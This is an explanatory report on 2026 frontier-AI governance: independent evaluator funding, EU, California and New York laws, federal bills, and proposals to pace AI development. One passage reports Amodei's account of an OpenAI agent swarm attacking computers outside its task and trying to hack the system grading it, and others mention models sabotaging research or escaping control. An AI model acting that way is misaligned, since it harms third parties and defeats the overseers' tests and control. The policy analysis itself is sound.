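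Developers would barely notice a charge of 0.05%. If the maker of Heron covered it by using 0.05% less compute, nine months of training would take about three hours longer. At 1.1%, the top rate of Britain's gambling levy, it would take about three days longer.

### Access, expertise and capture

Evaluators would also need access to unreleased models, which funding alone would not provide. Koivula and Tlaie suggest secure environments where evaluators can test a model but not copy it, and encrypted methods of analysis that protect trade secrets. They also want a protected channel for reporting interference, and penalties for companies that retaliate.

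In the Six Cities case, Harvard gave HEI records that it would not release to Harvard's critics, because it trusted HEI to keep them confidential. A fund with a similar reputation might get access that developers would deny to a hostile researcher. Anthropic and OpenAI have let some outside evaluators work inside their companies, but only a law or a binding contract would oblige a developer to admit an evaluator it had come to dislike.

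Qualified people may be harder to find than money. Many people who know how to test a frontier model have worked for a developer, and may still own shares in it or hope to work for one later. The proposed fund would accept only evaluators with a record of finding weaknesses and good security of their own. It would also rotate them after a set period, as Britain requires for the auditors of listed companies. Rotation reduces the risk that evaluators grow too close to the developers they assess, but if only a handful of teams can do the work, they will mostly swap clients with one another, and each will need time to learn an unfamiliar system.

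Gambling research has the same problem. The anthropologist Rebecca Cassidy told Times Higher Education that researchers who have taken an industry's money should generally wait five years before joining work of this kind. John McAlaney, a psychologist who studies online gambling, replied that such a ban would exclude nearly every established scholar, since almost all had received grants from GambleAware, a charity that gambling companies supported. For AI, it seems more workable to have a shorter ban and require researchers to sell any shares in AI companies. The fund could also pay to train new evaluators, though this would take a few years to help.

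To guard against capture, Koivula and Tlaie would have an independent non-profit run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society, and require a second person to check important decisions. These rules would make it harder to pressure an individual evaluator, but they would not stop several large contributors from cutting their payments after a series of unfavorable reports. A compulsory rate would prevent that. A second funder with different interests might too, as the EPA has been for HEI, although the recent cut in its air pollution grant shows that governments are not always reliable either.

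The fund would have no power to hold back a model that failed its tests. HEI has no such power over cars, but the EPA can use HEI's findings to set limits on pollution. Koivula and Tlaie would rely partly on insurers, who could charge developers less if an independent evaluator had examined their models. For that to work, the law would have to make developers liable for the harm their models cause. Insurers would also have to price a risk that has little history and where one flaw could produce claims from thousands of customers on the same day.

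## Laws and bills that make AI developers assess risks

Only a government can force every developer to have its models assessed. As of December 2026, laws in the European Union and California require this for the most capable models, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers pay for the assessments, carry out most of them and decide how much to spend.

| Law | What developers must assess | When | Who checks | Can a bad finding stop release? |
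|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (general-purpose models with systemic risk) | Serious risks to health, safety, rights and society | Before release and for as long as the model is in use | The European Commission's AI Office | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model but does not approve it in advance |
| California's S.B. 53 | Catastrophic risks, including those from internal use | By the time of release, with regular summaries on internal use | A state emergency office receives reports; the attorney general can sue | No |
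| New York's RAISE Act | Largely the same as in California | By the time of release | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; the attorney general can sue | No |

The United States has no federal law of this kind. Members of Congress have put forward three proposals, and the White House has improvised.

### Two assessments under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 applies its strictest rules for general-purpose AI to models with "systemic risk", meaning models powerful enough to cause serious harm across the Union. The law presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, and the European Commission can add models trained with less. Developers must test these models, including by simulating attacks on them. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties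 began in August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply.

A voluntary Code of Practice details how developers can comply with the law. Those that sign it must examine at least four dangers: cyberattacks, loss of control, large-scale manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They may release a model only if they judge the remaining risk acceptable under criteria they write themselves. Meta refused to sign, so it must show in another way that it complies with the law.

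Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model itself and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that the European regime covers more models, risks and kinds of harm than any American state law.

The AI Act also requires a fundamental rights impact assessment, but organisations that use AI must carry it out. A public body must complete one before it first uses a high-risk system, for example to decide who qualifies for welfare. Banks that use AI to judge borrowers and insurers that use it to price life or health cover must do the same. They must describe whom the system will affect, how it could harm them, who will supervise it and what will happen if something goes wrong. They must then notify a national authority,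 but do not have to wait for its approval.

This assessment is close to risk mapping because it covers particular people in a particular place. But the welfare office pays for it, and by then the developer has finished and sold the system. The requirement was due to take effect in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, and in spring 2026 the European Parliament and the member states' governments backed a new date of 2 December 2027.

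### California and New York

In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a much stricter bill, S.B. 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. CSIS notes that none of the newer bills it examined in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York contains this "kill switch" requirement.

A year later Newsom signed S.B. 53, which has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk, and review it every year. When they release a model, they must publish a summary of the model's catastrophic risk assessment. The California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), which advises the state legislature, describes the law's requirements as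 mostly public reporting.

A risk is catastrophic under S.B. 53 if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. This definition leaves out harm that builds up gradually across separate incidents. If Heron, the imaginary bug-fixing model, helped criminals shut down sixty hospitals in unconnected attacks, and one patient died at each, no single incident would reach the threshold.

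New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, follows California's law closely. It gives developers 72 hours to report serious safety incidents, whereas California normally allows 15 days.

Legislators in New York and California tried to make AI developers hire outside evaluators. According to CSIS, the first version of New York's RAISE Act included this requirement, but it met fierce opposition and was removed before the bill was signed. Legislators added it to California's S.B. 53 in July 2025, but the final text omitted it. Developers in both states now only have to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator. Illinois's S.B. 315, from 2026, makes third-party evaluation compulsory.

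### Voluntary tests and improvised powers in Washington

The Trump administration came to office opposed to AI regulation, including state regulation. Its position shifted after April 2026, when Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. Kevin Hassett, a senior economic adviser to the president, said the White House was considering an order under which future models with security implications would be released "after they've been proven safe".

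The order that followed in June created only a voluntary framework, under which companies can let the government examine a model before release. By then, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had made testing agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

On 12 June, the US government used export controls to bar anyone who was not a US citizen from Mythos and its sister model Fable, and Anthropic withdrew both. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that the models returned on 1 July, and that OpenAI at first limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A bad finding can therefore stop a release in the United States, although no statute specifies what the finding must be or who must make it. LawAI, a legal research group, objects that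 the government is using powers that were not designed for frontier AI, without due process for the company. It wants Congress to replace those powers.

Hashim, Irwin and Ford report in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

### Three proposals in Congress

All three federal proposals would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ mainly in who tests the models and whether developers need permission to release them.

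| Proposal | Sponsors | Who tests | Control over release |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Rep. Lori Trahan | Independent verification organisations | The government can block a dangerous model, but there are no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | Independent verification organisations | The developer needs approval before each release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block them |

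The MONITOR Act is closest to the drug approval system. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Schiff argued that some companies' willingness to admit independent monitors was promising, but that legislation had to require all companies to admit them.

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. Its evaluators would test models before even the developer's own staff used them. CAISI could limit how fast a developer's models improve, or the "inputs" to developing them. The draft would also make developers liable for some of the harm their models cause. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs described it as "a floor – not a ceiling" for state laws. Its main weakness is that most of its measures would take 18 months to start, and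 by then developers may have replaced their current models several times. The power to halt a model in an emergency would start almost at once.

The FRONTIER Act began as a bipartisan bill. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republicans, including lead sponsor Jay Obernolte, and three Democrats as sponsors of the July version. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of Trahan's revision. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which contains the July text, describes in detail how a system of private verifiers might work.

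Under that text, the regulator would license verification organisations that had shown their independence from the AI industry. Each would assess whether a developer kept catastrophic risk at an acceptable level, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risks. A verifier could lose its licence if models it had passed turned out not to meet that standard, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer ignored. A verifier would therefore have more to fear from the regulator than Arthur Andersen did when it audited Enron, which gives it a reason to be strict even with a client that pays well.

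The July definition of acceptable risk is less reassuring, because somebody would have to weigh benefits such as faster drug discovery against risks such as a small chance of a mass poisoning. A developer that is optimistic about its product's benefits could justify a great deal of risk. Wasil and colleagues propose fixed limits on the probability of each disaster, which have their own problems but would not let large benefits excuse a high risk.

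The July text also lets the regulator raise the compute threshold of 10^26 operations but not lower it. If developers learn to train equally dangerous models with less compute, some of those models will fall outside the law, and only Congress could extend it to cover them.

Congress has passed none of these proposals. When the current Congress ends in early January 2027, any bills that have not become law will lapse, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

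### What Anthropic asked for

*Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's plan for federal regulation published in June 2026, argues that transparency laws like California's, which the company had supported, are no longer enough. The plan would cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations, the same compute threshold Europe uses. It would exempt smaller companies by covering only developers that earned more than $500 million in AI-related revenue or spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development.

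The plan covers four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and AI systems that automate AI research and so amplify the other three. Developers would test their models, publish regular risk reports and pay at least one independent evaluator to review them. The government could "block or deter" the deployment of a model that posed a significant risk of catastrophe, and fines would be linked to worldwide revenue. Congress would override state laws only if the federal law was at least as strong as the plan.

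Anthropic showed lawmakers a narrower, confidential draft bill, which Politico published in October. It would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The danger had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. Developers could pay their own evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the results.

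The word "imminent" could matter a great deal. Suppose evaluators find, a month before release, that Heron can break into most hospital networks. Heron's developer could argue that the risk is serious but not imminent, because nobody has attacked a hospital yet. The model may already be widely used by the time a criminal plans an attack.

Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably made it harder to stop a dangerous release than it already was. An Anthropic spokesperson defended the bill as a set of "sensible policies" that put the June framework into law. After the criticism, the company said it would revise the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). In November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published broader principles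 for legislation.

### A California initiative that tried to do everything

The most complete draft of a law that would make AI developers study and pay for the harm they cause came from a private citizen, Alexander Oldham of Point Richmond, California. He filed it as ballot initiative 25-0034 in December 2025 and amended it in January, but withdrew it before it reached voters. Hackeling (2026) announced the withdrawal in *Initiative*, a memorandum to county clerks dated 26 February. No state is considering the measure now, but its 28 pages show the questions such a law would have to settle.

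The initiative, Oldham's *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act* (2026), sorts the costs that developers leave for others to bear into five categories:

- lost jobs and income
- threats to physical safety, infrastructure and computer security
- AI systems that escape human control
- manipulation of elections and public debate
- dangerous concentration of economic or political power

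Every frontier developer with substantial research operations in California would need a public protection plan showing how it would prevent, reduce or compensate for harm in each category. The developer would update the plan every year and before each "capability expansion". Until a new state commission wrote its own definition, the term would include training a model with 50% more compute than the company's previous best, reaching five million new Californian users within six months, letting a model work unsupervised for more than 24 hours, or weakening its safeguards.

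Another trigger was a 20% improvement on any of several named benchmarks. It shows how quickly such definitions go out of date, since a model that already gets 90% of the answers right can't score 20% higher.

The commission could make a developer pay for harm only if it showed a link between the harm and the developer's own systems. The obligation would have to be roughly proportional to the harm's size and probability. For lost jobs, the commission would need substantial evidence that the losses had happened or were reasonably certain, and it could not charge a developer for more than its share. Suppose the commission expected Heron to replace 400 software testers, and its developer paid for retraining in advance. If none of the losses happened within three years, the developer would get a refund or a credit. Developers could also offset harm with AI services instead of cash.

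These limits protect companies from arbitrary charges, but they suit some of the five categories better than others. Economists can count lost jobs, though they will disagree about the cause. It is much harder to determine how much one model contributed to a distorted election or a growing concentration of power.

### Notice, delay and the charge

A developer whose plan matched the industry's best practice could get a one-year certificate and would then need to give only 14 days' notice before an expansion. Other developers would have to give 45 days' notice and assess the possible harms themselves. The commission could then make its own assessment and delay the expansion for up to 180 days, or until the developer fixed the problem.

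The initiative forbids delaying the whole industry, and the commission could order a delay only if a certified company had already shown that something better was feasible. Suppose Heron's uncertified developer has no plan for warning hospitals about the faults Heron finds, while a certified rival warns every hospital a month before each release. The commission could delay Heron until its developer did something equivalent. But if no developer warned hospitals, the commission could not delay any of them for that reason, however serious the danger.

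This would have rewarded developers for finding better precautions, because a good idea could have become a standard that slowed their competitors. But it would also have given developers a reason not to raise the standard if they all wanted to move quickly. The leaders could have advanced after two weeks' notice, so the initiative would mostly have kept careless companies from overtaking careful ones, without slowing the leaders. The one exception was an emergency order, for which the commission would have needed substantial evidence of a clear and present danger of catastrophe, imminent loss of human control or deliberate evasion of safety controls. The order would have lasted 14 days, with an extension of up to 60 days after a hearing.

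The commission would have collected up to 0.5% of each company's revenue from California every year. Companies without revenue would have paid according to their research spending in the state. The maximum was $20 million, so a company with $10 billion of Californian revenue would have paid no more than 0.2%. The commission could have spent the money only on administering the act, which included its own harm assessments. The industry would therefore have funded some independent risk mapping, but not a general research programme like the one that Britain's gambling levy supports.

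The Legislative Analyst's Office expected the commission to cost tens of millions of dollars a year. Two or three companies paying the maximum could have covered that. The office also warned that companies might respond to the rules by changing their research or investment in California, with an uncertain effect on tax revenue.

### No fixed share for safety

The EU AI Act, S.B. 53 and the RAISE Act do not require developers to spend a minimum share of their budgets on safety, and neither did Oldham's initiative. The published summaries of the three federal proposals do not mention such a requirement. Legislators have specified what developers must find out and disclose, but have let companies decide how much to spend.

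The SAFE AI Act's power over "inputs" might come closest in practice. If CAISI limited the compute used to develop new models, a developer could not get around the limit by raising its total budget, as it could with a requirement to spend one-third of that budget on safety.

### What compliance costs

Developers do not seem to have published what any of these laws costs them. The testing itself is probably cheap for the largest companies. Astral Codex Ten's guess is that a big company's dangerous-capability tests cost $25 million a year. That is about 0.1% of what Anthropic would spend on compute and infrastructure in a year at its rate in the second quarter of 2026.

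The same testing cost would be a heavier burden for a company at the lower end of the range. The July FRONTIER text defines a "large" developer as one with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over the previous three years, or about $333 million a year. Spending $25 million on tests would take 7.5% of that minimum annual budget. But the text would require the full assessment by a licensed verifier only from "very large" developers, with revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion over three years. Smaller developers would still need a yearly outside audit.

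Differences between laws add to the cost of compliance. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the first federal draft, in June 2026, defined both catastrophic risk and safety incidents differently from the state laws, so a company might have to report a fault under one law but not another. Supporters of the July bill cited such differences to argue for one national standard instead of what Representative Scott Peters, quoted by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, called a "fifty-state patchwork". Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, told the Washington Examiner (*The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*) that the June draft would replace "a state floor with a federal ceiling".

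None of the current federal proposals would override stronger state laws, so companies would face some variation in the rules. CSIS's comparison suggests this may be manageable, because nearly all the rules require a safety framework, its publication, a risk assessment and measures to reduce the risk. A developer can therefore reuse much of the same work. Delays would probably cost developers more than preparing the documents, but only some of the proposals would impose delays, and neither S.B. 53 nor the RAISE Act does.

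### Paperwork without effect

A stronger criticism is that the laws in force may change very little. CSIS found that states passed modest bills that mirrored existing industry practice and rejected bills that would have required more. For developers that already published safety frameworks, S.B. 53 set a deadline and a format for work they were mostly doing already.

Penalties are also low compared with the companies' spending. The maximum penalty under S.B. 53 is $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure about every 24 minutes in the second quarter of 2026. The July FRONTIER bill would have allowed up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Oldham's initiative would have allowed up to 20% of Californian revenue for an expansion that defied a delay order.

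Still, a developer in California that violates its own published framework now breaks the law, whereas before it risked only embarrassment. It can weaken the framework, much as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its promise to pause training, but it must publish the change and its reasons within 30 days. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. The rules on internal use give the state some information about models the public has not seen, though it is unclear whether officials can do anything useful with it.

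### Who has the staff to check

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal under which CAISI would have to evaluate each frontier model before release. CAISI could not block a model, and the developer could release it if CAISI missed its deadline. The institute points out that the strength of such a requirement depends on the agency's capacity to keep up with every release. American drug law had the same weakness until 1962, and so did Oldham's initiative, under which an expansion would go ahead if the commission did not respond in time.

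Writing the rules can also take years. The institute notes that the United States passed a law in 2022 on reporting cyber incidents and four years later had still not settled which incidents companies must report. An AI regulator would have to define much less familiar events while the technology kept changing.

The FRONTIER and MONITOR bills would ease the shortage by letting private organisations do the testing. The regulator would need fewer testers, but it would have to judge whether each organisation's methods were good enough, and the organisations would recruit from the same small group of experts. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies, where they could learn about a model while it was being developed rather than starting once it was finished. The government would have to compete with developers' salaries to attract these evaluators. Oldham anticipated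 this problem by letting the California commission pay more than the usual state rates.

Congress could also make developers wait for the regulator to finish its review, even past the deadline. That would protect the public from a rushed or missing review, but any staff shortage at the regulator would delay developers, including those with safe models.

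## Proposals and decisions to slow frontier AI in 2026

The AI laws passed by the European Union, California and New York do not limit how fast a developer may improve its models. Until 2026, demands for such a limit came mostly from outside the frontier companies. That year, employees of these companies, and then their leaders, began to ask for pacing, which means limiting how fast AI capabilities advance without stopping development.

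### A pause that no developer took

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter asking all AI labs to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted the labs to use the time to agree on safety rules that outside experts would check, and governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused to pause. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

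No frontier developer stopped training, and Musk launched a new one, xAI, that July. People who shared the institute's fears disagreed about what would count as a pause and whether it would help. By October, Bengio and Russell were also asking for a third of research budgets to go to safety, which developers could do without stopping training. The institute went further in 2025, calling for a ban on superintelligence until the public supported it and scientists broadly agreed that it could be safe. AI Safety Newsletter counted over 50,000 signatories.

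Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, still thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he argues that nobody could have said what to do with the extra time. He says the models of 2023 were too weak to act coherently on their own or to deceive anyone in a significant way, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. His argument is fair for laboratory research but less convincing for the letter's other purpose, because companies and governments could have agreed on rules and inspectors before the models became dangerous. Three years later, the companies' own staff complained that nobody had the tools to slow development.

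### Employees ask for brakes

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies published an open letter to the US government, as Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. Within two days the letter had more than 1,200 signatories, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic.

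The letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. It said that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. It asked the government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" such development.

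Frontier lab employees who signed an open letter asked for a way to slow AI development later but did not call for a slowdown now, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out (Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). This probably made the letter easier to sign, because supporters did not have to agree on when to slow down. One signatory, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted developers to start designing the mechanisms for a slowdown without waiting for the government.

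Anthropic had already suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI development, loosely modelled on nuclear arms agreements, but gave few details. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician who writes about algorithms and society, told Scientific American that he did not consider the proposal a genuine call to slow down. He thought Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted to continue "full speed ahead".

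### Amodei's September essay

Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind about slowing down. One is that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI models increasingly help to build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. A later estimate by METR, a non-profit evaluator, supports his claim. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

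Amodei's other reason is the breach at Hugging Face that led OpenAI to pause some of its training. In his account, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computers unrelated to their task, which nobody had asked them to attack. Some agents sacrificed themselves so the group could succeed, and the swarm tried to hack the system grading its performance. Nobody was hurt and the damage was minimal. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar motives could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That is a guess by the head of a competing company, but he adds that Anthropic has had similar, less serious incidents.

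Amodei proposed three steps. Each frontier developer would give outside evaluators continuing access to its systems, much like an employee has. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law prevented this. Finally, democracies would seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Amodei thought that an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger, but that democracies could slow down by no more than their companies' lead over China's.

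The essay appeared on 12 September, and the heads of the main American rivals endorsed it the same day. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Musk, who had stayed out of earlier industry calls for a slowdown, wrote within an hour that "Dario is right". OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that frontier development needed pacing and said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year because it had too much safety work to do. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the direction but said the details needed work.

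None of them promised a specific rate or date. On 29 September, the companies signed the voluntary White House accord on monitoring their models. Eleven weeks after the essay, Congress had passed no new law and there was still no enforcement, as VandeHei and Allen (2026) observe in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*.

### Five principles and Anthropic's own steps

On 30 November Amodei published an outline for federal legislation, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). It has five principles, and Anthropic has taken a voluntary step towards each.

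| Principle | What the law would require | What Anthropic does voluntarily |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a developer starts to train a frontier model or use it internally; public disclosure of serious incidents | Publishes risk reports and reviews models before its staff use them |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by government agencies or organisations they license | Has a testing agreement with the Commerce Department |
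| Embedded evaluators | Roughly employee-like access for independent evaluators | Has given METR staff such access |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next | Waits 14 days, as an experiment |
| Pacing the frontier | No training or deployment beyond certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security | Delayed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks |

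These principles would let the government block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Anthropic's confidential draft bill, which leaked in October, would have let the government block a model only if the risk was "imminent", so the November outline is stronger. The eventual law would mostly set a minimum that states could exceed, and obeying it would not protect a developer from lawsuits.

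The waiting period is the newest idea in the outline. Amodei wants to prevent "full" self-improvement, in which models build their own successors without human intervention or understanding, while still allowing the routine help AI has given engineers for years. Suppose a second version of Heron, the imaginary bug-fixing model, finishes training on 1 March and is much better at AI research than the first. With a 60-day wait, the developer could sell the new version immediately but could not use it to develop a third until 30 April. Until then, its researchers could continue working with the first version, but more slowly than they would with the second.

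The rule would cover only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so its effect would depend heavily on how a regulator defined that phrase. A developer could release an improved Heron every few weeks, with no single improvement large enough to trigger a wait. A regulator could prevent this by comparing each new model with the best one that had already completed its wait.

Under Anthropic's version, the new Heron could be used in the research from 15 March. The 14-day wait applies to each model that "advances the frontier" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Amodei recommends that everyone wait four to six times as long. He argues for a law partly because Anthropic would lose ground if it waited longer than its rivals. "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law," he wrote.

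In October, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees access as embedded evaluators. The company cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

### Six weeks' delay, two or three days' effect

Anthropic delayed the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January. Amodei wrote that the company wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment. No security incident had prompted the delay, and Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

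Some readers wondered whether the pause was a real delay. One commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) suggested that Anthropic might just have finished pre-training other models and already planned to use its chips for post-training. Another replied that an employee would expose such a trick. METR's evaluators may be better placed to check than either commenter, since they can see the company's internal workings.

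Even a genuine delay may barely affect when dangerous capabilities arrive. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that delaying a pre-training run by six weeks while other research continues would postpone them by a median of two to three days (Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The estimate comes from the group's own simulation of how AI models gradually take over AI research and speed it up, run under a wide range of assumptions.

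Two to three days is about 6% of six weeks. The effect is small because pre-training is only one part of the work. Between November and January, Anthropic's researchers can keep running experiments, refining existing models and looking for better training methods. The delayed run can use what they learn, so the model will come later but will probably be better than the one they would have started in November.

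The estimate comes from a group that wants a much longer slowdown, and it depends on the group's model of a process nobody has seen in full. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this delay. The figure also leaves out the delay's main purpose, because six weeks of security work could prevent a theft even if the next dangerous capability arrived on almost the same day.

Amodei considers six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He may be right that it matters to Anthropic, which could lose its lead, and the AI Futures Project may also be right that it has little effect on capabilities. A company that slows down alone can lose a good deal commercially without giving the public much more time.

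### OpenAI's suggested limit

OpenAI leaders Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman also called for shared limits on 30 November, proposing that developers prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold of intelligence. They warned that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it was vastly beyond their understanding, VandeHei and Allen report.

Pachocki suggested that developers could set such a limit by agreeing not to train models below a certain perplexity until researchers had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so better models have lower scores. For a text of *N* tokens (words or pieces of words), it is exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability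 of 1 in 10 would have a perplexity of 10.

Perplexity is easier to check than a written argument that a model is safe, but developers could still manipulate it. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a very capable model that assigns zero probability to every word containing the letter Z. A single such word makes the perplexity infinite. An auditor would notice this trick at once, but might find it harder to judge a change in how the developer divides text into tokens.

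The limit also covers only pre-training. Existing models may already be good enough for developers to produce a superhuman AI researcher through post-training alone. While the limit lasts, researchers would keep discovering better training methods that they could not yet use at full scale. If somebody stole these methods, or if the limit ended suddenly, capabilities could jump. Larsen and colleagues call this stored-up progress an overhang. They still support the proposal because the benefit of the time gained may outweigh the harm from the later acceleration. They would like it to restrict research on training methods too.

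### Four ways to enforce a slower pace

In August, the AI Futures Project set out four options for the US government. All of them depend on auditors with inside access to AI companies, but the auditors would have to look for different things depending on the option.

| Option | Example of the rule | What an inspector would have to observe |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | All working compute serves outside customers | That no chips are training or improving a frontier model |
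| Minimum compute shares | At least 70% of compute for customers and 25% for published safety research | How the company uses its chips, whether the customers are genuine, and whether the safety results are public |
| Lag on research models | Only models that finished training at least nine months ago may help with AI research | When each model finished training, and which of its tasks count as AI research |
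| Monthly risk limit | Each company keeps the risk of existential catastrophe below 1% a month | Training methods, safeguards, security, incidents and plans, in enough detail to estimate future risk |

The pause is the simplest option, and the group thinks the government could impose it with little preparation. Companies would keep their income from existing models. They could weaken the pause by generating large amounts of training data before it began, and their staff could keep finding ways to run models more efficiently. The group therefore sees it as a stopgap until the government can introduce rules that let training resume.

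The minimum shares would leave 5% of compute for capability research. Research has recently taken at least half of OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute spending, presumably mostly for capabilities, so the minimums would cut capability research by around nine tenths. This cut would also be much harder to offset with extra money than the cut from a one-third safety share. A developer that now uses half its compute for capabilities would need ten times as many chips to maintain the same amount of capability research, and enough customers to occupy 70% of them.

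That gives developers a reason to disguise their own use of their models as customer use. For example, a developer could pay a friendly company to generate training data with the developer's model and send the data back. The AI Futures Project would therefore forbid developers to buy AI-generated data from outside or to train on their customers' data.

For the safety share, it suggests avoiding the problem of defining safety research by requiring the developer to publish the results and, with a few exceptions, the code. The developer could still use this compute for capability research, but it would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors. Inspectors would mainly need to check that the developer had published everything. However, a developer might keep its best methods out of the safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the research less relevant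 to its newest models. The group would start with a share of about 5%, low enough to do little harm even if developers misused all of it, and raise the share once the rules worked.

The nine-month lag is a longer version of Amodei's waiting period. The public would usually get a model before it could speed up the developer's own research, and so would have time to adapt. The lag would also delay when a model could sabotage that research or train its successor to share its goals. But inspectors would have to read records of what the models were doing and decide which tasks counted as AI research. Fixing a bug in the software that trains the next Heron probably is AI research, but if Heron fixes a bug in the software that monitors the next Heron, that may be safety work, and a developer would want an exemption. The group advises the government to use either the lag or the compute shares, but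 not both.

The monthly risk limit comes closest to the real aim, because it would let a company move quickly when that was safe, but it is also the hardest to check. Several independent assessors would estimate the chance that a company's operations over a coming period would lead to an irreversible AI takeover, and the regulator would average their estimates. These estimates could not be tested against a record of past takeovers, because none exists, and companies would press the assessors for low numbers. A government could also use such a subjective measure to punish a company it disliked.

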